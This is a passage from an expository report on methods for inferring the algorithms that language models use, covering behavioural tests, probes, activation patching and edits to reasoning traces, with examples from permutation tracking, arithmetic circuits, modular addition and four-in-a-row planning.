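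The researchers don't think this overturns most of the findings about people. The false interaction is tiny in the original task, people usually learn the structure of the task beforehand, and about 200 trials are probably too few for them to discover the alternative strategies. The researchers are more worried about the findings about animals, because animals train for much longer.

Tests of language models can go wrong in much the same way. A tester may leave out a relevant predictor, as the simple regression did, or never think of a strategy like the latent-state one. The reason for trusting the human results also applies less well to language models, because it depends on people having had little practice, and a model may have trained on a huge number of similar problems.

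Akam and colleagues suggested changing the task so that at times A usually leads to b, and B to a. A planner can keep track of this change, but a fixed rule such as "after a reward in a, choose A" stops working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment with this change.

Even outcome devaluation, the traditional test of planning, may not prove that a learner plans. In this experiment, an animal learns to press two levers for two different foods, and the researchers then make one food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. If the animal presses that food's lever less before receiving the food from it again, it seems to be anticipating the outcome. Akam and colleagues call this test the gold standard. But according to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free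 mechanisms*, a learner that stores which states usually follow which can also respond to devaluation, without simulating the future step by step.

### The case for behavioural testing

A test can be very useful without identifying the mechanism. A model that followed the greedy rule exactly would return 5 on [3, 5, 4]. If a model reliably returns 7, we know it doesn't follow that rule without having to look inside the network.

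Allowing for noise makes little difference. Suppose one hypothesis is that the model follows the greedy rule but makes random errors on 5% of lists, and the other is that it follows the correct recurrence with the same error rate. A correct answer on a diagnostic list is then at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the recurrence. If errors are independent, correct answers on five different diagnostic lists are at least $19^5$, or about 2.5 million, times as likely. This is overwhelming evidence against the greedy rule, but it doesn't favour the recurrence over another rule that also gets those five lists right.

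Daw and colleagues' evidence against a pure habit of repeating rewarded choices still stands, because people's choices contradicted a definite prediction of that hypothesis. Their inference that people plan needs more support, since it depends on which other strategies could produce the same choices.

Behavioural tests can also predict failures. Hoffman argued that a model of a judge can be scientifically useful if it predicts the judgements, even if it resembles nothing inside the judge. If the greedy rule matches a language model's wrong answers on hundreds of fresh lists, a developer can expect the language model to answer 61 on [60, 61, 60] and avoid using it for similar problems. This applies whether the language model carries out the greedy rule step by step or uses another process that gives the same answers.

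Predictions from behavioural tests are most reliable for inputs like those tested. The planner and the latent-state agent behave almost identically until the usual routes to a and b swap, and then they behave very differently. The mechanism therefore matters in practice to anyone who expects a system to face new conditions. Behavioural tests can still create those conditions on purpose, but the tester first has to think of a rival mechanism that would respond to them differently.

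## Checking the result inside the model

Correct answers don't show whether the model used the left-to-right sweep or the right-to-left one. A researcher who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a prompt. Probes test whether the activations contain a particular quantity, and interventions test whether changing the activations changes the answer.

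For the list [3, 5, 4, 6], the best sum is 11. The left-to-right sweep stores 3, 5, 7 and 11. The right-to-left sweep stores 6, 6, 11 and 11, and the greedy rule takes the 6 and then the 5. All three return 11, but only the left-to-right sweep computes 7. If the model stores a 7 that affects its answer, that would be evidence that it uses the left-to-right sweep.

### Probing

A probe is a simple, often linear, model that predicts a quantity from the activations. The researcher trains it on some prompts and scores it on others, without changing the language model. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the language model may never use it and may not even have computed it.

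In the three-number task, a probe can score well even if the network hasn't computed the best sum. A weighted sum of the three numbers predicts the best sum so well that a linear probe could reach an R² of 0.93 on a network that only copied the numbers into its activations. A more powerful probe could learn to compute max(b, a + c) itself and score close to 1. The researcher should therefore train the same probe directly on the input numbers and count only how much the probe trained on activations improves on that score.

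In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) compared probes with direct questions. They asked five open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, for features of 1,341 instances of bin packing, graph colouring, job-shop scheduling and knapsack problems. Most of the features were surface statistics, such as the number of items or the average weight. They also trained probes to predict the same features from the last layer's activations while the model read the instance without a question.

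The models reliably reported numbers that appear in the instance, such as the number of nodes in a graph, but did much worse at finding a maximum or computing an average. Probing worked better than asking the models on some of the harder features, but neither method was better on every feature. Asking for a short explanation before the value made the smallest model less accurate and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model more accurate. On the hardest features, the gpt-oss models often declined to give a value, while the Llama models tended to give a wrong one.

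A tester therefore can't rule out a heuristic based on average weight just because the model gets the average wrong when asked. The activations may contain an approximate average that influences the model's choices. The probes don't show that this happens, and Da Ros and colleagues say that decoding a feature doesn't prove that the model computes it.

Another reason for caution is how they reduced the activations to one set of numbers per instance. They took the average over all tokens, the maximum over all tokens, or the activations at the last token alone. If each token's activations contain only one item's weight, averaging over tokens can produce the average weight even though the model never computed it. Only the last-token version avoids this problem.

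Probes can still be useful when nobody knows whether the model uses the information they detect. The same activations were about as good as expert-designed features at predicting which of several solving programs would do best on an instance.

### Activation patching and causal abstraction

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another prompt. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used it to study models that read a series of rearrangements of a few objects and give the resulting order. One of their experiments goes like this:

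1. Run the model on a "clean" series and save its activations.
2. Change the first rearrangement, so that the final order is different, and run the model on this "corrupted" series.
3. Run the corrupted series again, but overwrite the activations at the first few positions of one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards the clean one.

For the last step, let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The normalized logit difference is

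$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If LD is 4 on the clean series, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, NLD is 0.75. A value of 0 means the overwritten activations made no difference, and 1 means they fully restored the clean answer.

Patching shows where the model keeps information that affects its answer. To test a whole algorithm, the researcher also needs to predict what the answer will be after each patch. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that part always has the same effect on the answer as changing the variable. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Sasaki and colleagues ran this kind of test when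 they swapped numeral and unit cues.

Suppose a researcher thinks that some part of a network stores $M_2$, the best sum from the first two numbers. On [3, 5, 4], $M_2$ is 5 and the answer is 7. On [2, 9, 8], $M_2$ is 9 and the answer is 10. If the researcher copies that part's values from the second run into the first, a network that follows the sweep should return max(9, 3 + 4) = 9. Since 9 is not the correct answer for either list, a network that returns it has passed a fairly demanding test.

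But the part might store only the second number, for use in the rule max(b, a + c). That number is also 9, so this rival rule predicts the same answer. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to copy from a list such as [9, 2, 8], where $M_2$ is 9 but the second number is 2. The sweep still predicts 9, but the rival rule now predicts max(2, 7) = 7. Interventions need diagnostic instances, as behavioural tests do, and a researcher who hadn't thought of the rival rule would have no reason to choose this list.

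### Two ways to track a permutation

In the task used by Li and colleagues, each token stands for a rearrangement. With three objects in the order ABC, the token 213 swaps the first two and gives BAC, and 132 then swaps the last two and gives BCA. The model must give the order after every token, without writing out any steps. Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 rearrangements for three objects, which have six possible orders, and another million for five objects, which have 120. They trained models on 90% of the series and kept the rest for analysis. Most of the detailed results come from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers.

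They considered four procedures. A sequential model would apply one rearrangement per layer. With 12 layers, it could follow only about 12 rearrangements, so accuracy at 100 rules out this procedure without any internal evidence. A parallel model would need the same number of layers for a sequence of any length, which is possible for three objects but, as far as theorists know, not for five.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements first. It relies on the fact that grouping doesn't matter: applying $a_0a_1$ and then $a_2a_3$ has the same effect as applying all four in turn. If $h_{t,l}$ is what position t stores after layer l, then

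$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

Each position holds the combined effect of two rearrangements after one layer, four after two layers and $2^l$ after l layers. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because $2^7$ is 128.

The parity-associative algorithm starts with a shortcut for finding the parity of the final order. A rearrangement is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. The parity of the final order depends only on how many rearrangements in the input are odd, so a model can find it by counting them, without tracking any object. This rules out half the possible orders. The model then uses an associative procedure to determine which of the remaining orders is correct.

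The parity is always correct, although Li and colleagues call it a heuristic. A model would be using a heuristic in this report's sense if it computed only the parity and guessed the rest. It would then be right a third of the time with three objects and one time in 60 with five.

The two algorithms leave different traces:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the first positions | The number needed to restore the answer roughly doubles with each layer | The same if both answers have equal parity; otherwise, early layers fix the parity |
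| Probe for the final order | Accuracy grows roughly exponentially with depth | The same |
| Probe for parity | Fails, or succeeds only in the last layer | Succeeds from early layers on |
| Attention | Tree-like links between positions | Some early components attend mainly to odd rearrangements |
| Longer series | Order and parity become unreliable at the same length | Parity stays reliable for longer |
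| Course of training | The model learns both together | The model learns parity first |

The doubling in the first row comes from the way the first rearrangement's effect spreads through the network. In a series of eight, the effect reaches position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. To restore the clean answer, the researcher has to overwrite position 1 before the first layer, positions 1 and 2 after it, positions 1 to 4 after the second, and all eight after the third.

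The trained models fell into two groups that matched these two columns, and patching and probing always placed a given model in the same group. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or fully parallel procedures. The attention patterns match less closely because the tree had redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues warn that the traces are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms, so another mechanism could leave the same traces.

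A tester can check two of the differences without looking inside the model, by measuring the accuracy of parity and order on longer series and by checking the parity of the wrong answers. With three objects, two of the five wrong orders have the correct parity, so random wrong answers would have the correct parity 40% of the time. If a series is past a parity-associative model's limit for order but not for parity, the model's wrong answers would almost always have the correct parity.

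Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one algorithm to the other, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had already trained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and the parity version if they hadn't.

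Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained new models to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain rearrangements tended to occur together, the models always learned the associative algorithm. Training on parity first produced the parity version, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training first to predict random tokens had no effect, and neither did starting with short series and moving to longer ones.

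For these later experiments, Li and colleagues classified each model by its accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full internal analysis. This is a good use of internal evidence. Once probes and patching have confirmed what a behavioural difference means in a few models, researchers can classify many more with the accuracy test, which takes less work. The link between accuracy and internal mechanism might not hold for other tasks, or for large models not trained specifically on permutations.

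### Inside the bag of heuristics

The claim that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics also came from patching. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activation of one component at a time with its activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads, the units that move information between positions, copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The later layers then produced the answer at that position, where a probe could decode it accurately from layer 16 on.

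To check that they had found the right components, the researchers replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. The remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough.

They then recorded how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and compared the prompts that activated it most with the prompts that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is even". If the overlap was above 60%, they assigned the rule to the neuron. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator this way.

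Two experiments tested whether the neurons matter. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons assigned to one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they used each prompt's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons it should depend on. Switching these off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons assigned to other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

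The explanation of the model's mistakes is weaker. On average, prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong, but such a small difference on 100 prompts doesn't explain much.

The ablations are good evidence that these neurons help produce the answer, but it is harder to say whether the neurons form a loose bag of rules. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 must receive information about both operands, and its label doesn't explain how the network worked out that the result is in that range. If some neurons narrow the result to 150–159 and others identify the last digit as 8, the answer must be 158. If both steps were always accurate, they would be a correct procedure for every subtraction. The neuron labels are therefore compatible with the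 more structured accounts by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Baeumel and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism consists of several parallel computations that determine the answer only in combination. This agrees with the earlier finding that many partial contributions add up, but a mechanism that also works on months is hard to describe as a set of unrelated rules memorized for arithmetic prompts.

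Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found that the smaller Gemma 2 2B handles addition less uniformly. Sun divided additions into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and estimated how much each connection in the network mattered for each type. Grouping the types by how their connections ranked in importance gave about five families, including one for sums with a longer first number and another for sums with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases.

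The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. With a correlation cutoff of 0.6 there are about five families, but with a cutoff of 0.4 there is only one. Sun also notes that the circuits that researchers find can depend heavily on the performance measure and threshold they choose. The difference in accuracy is firmer evidence that the model doesn't add reliably, and a tester could have found it just by swapping the numbers.

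### Two algorithms with perfect accuracy

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks trained only on addition modulo 59, where totals wrap around after 58. Two of these networks were right on every pair of numbers but used different algorithms. Both networks place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in language models, adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in.

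A network gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, where the whole number k sets the spacing around the circle, the scores for a + b are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For the correct answer, the last cosine is 1 in both formulas. The Clock's score is therefore always 1, while the Pizza's depends on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary 12-hour dial, four sums that all equal 8 get these scores:

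| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The 1 and the 7 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the dial, which belongs to no slice. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The Pizza network compensated by using several circles with different spacings. It was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle, 91.4% with three and all of them with six.

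To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined distance irrelevance. Let L(a, b) be the score of the correct answer. Then

$$q = \frac{\text{mean}_d\,[\text{std of } L \text{ over pairs with } a - b = d]}{\text{std of } L \text{ over all pairs}},$$

where std is the standard deviation. If the score depends only on the distance between a and b, q is 0. The Pizza network had a q of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85, and Zhong and colleagues give 0.4 as the usual dividing line. For a perfect Clock, every score would be equal and q would be 0/0, so the measure works only because real networks are imperfect.

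A tester can compute this measure from the model's output probabilities, without activations. Subtracting the average log-probability over all 59 answers from each answer's log-probability gives the scores. This works because the scores average zero in both formulas. Without that constraint, the ​scores couldn't be recovered, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two models that give identical answers may still differ in how confident they are.

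A second measure, which does require access to the network, compares how a small change to each number's position affects the scores. The Pizza uses only the average of the two positions, so the two effects are the same. The Clock multiplies the positions, so the effects usually differ. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

The Pizza network had no working attention, since it gave every position the same weight. When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored attention in other networks, the algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles, which means many used neither algorithm.

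*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these two algorithms are versions of the same one, because both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. On this account, each group of neurons narrows down the answer, and only the groups combined determine it. Both descriptions can be true at different levels of detail. The two-algorithm description is more useful for predicting which pairs a network will have the lowest confidence on, since only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

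### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which are much easier to read than activations. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these steps determine the model's choice. The models played four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a player can use any empty square. GPT-5 converted 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from 14 models into search trees, which record the moves considered, the replies expected, and so on. These trees closely matched trees made by people.

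The trees were shallow, with models looking ahead an average of 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated four to six for people, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because researchers inferred the human figure from people's moves and took the model figure from text. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After accounting for this, Chen and colleagues found that looking further ahead made no clear difference.

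They then tried to predict each move from its tree. A simple formula scored positions by patterns such as three in a row. The myopic rule scores only the position after the model's own first move. The full-tree rule scores the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best option for themselves. A third rule mixes the two. When it is the opponent's turn, the value of a position s is

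$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s'),$$

where h is the pattern score and s′ is any position that could follow. With γ at 0, this is the myopic rule, and with γ at 1, it is the full-tree rule. The best fit had γ close to 0 for every model tested. On the turns where only one of the two simpler rules predicted the move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

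These fits alone would be weak evidence, because the trees contain moves but not the model's written verdicts on them. If a model wrote that a line of play loses, the line's final position might still have a high pattern score. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the reasoning of three models and had each choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in only 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. Putting back the deeper analysis as well reduced this by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

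So the written reasoning does affect the move, but the deeper analysis adds almost nothing once the shallow paragraphs are there. The deeper analysis may still have shaped those paragraphs. If a model looks four moves ahead and then writes "this move is strong" in a shallow paragraph, that conclusion remains after the researcher deletes the analysis behind it. To test for this, the researcher could delete the deep analysis as soon as the model has written it and let the model write the rest again. The deletions also left most choices unchanged in two of the three models, so much of what decides a move may be in the opening survey of the board or outside the text.

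The same kind of edit works on the non-adjacent sum. While a model writes out the sweep for [3, 5, 4, 6], the tester stops it after the second step, changes the 5 in that step to a 6, and lets it continue. If the model uses the written steps, it answers 12 instead of the correct 11. An answer of 11 is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the written steps or may have detected the error and corrected it.

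Both kinds of edit require the complete reasoning and a way to restart the model from altered text. Proprietary models return only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues could analyse just 14 of the 27 models in their tournament.
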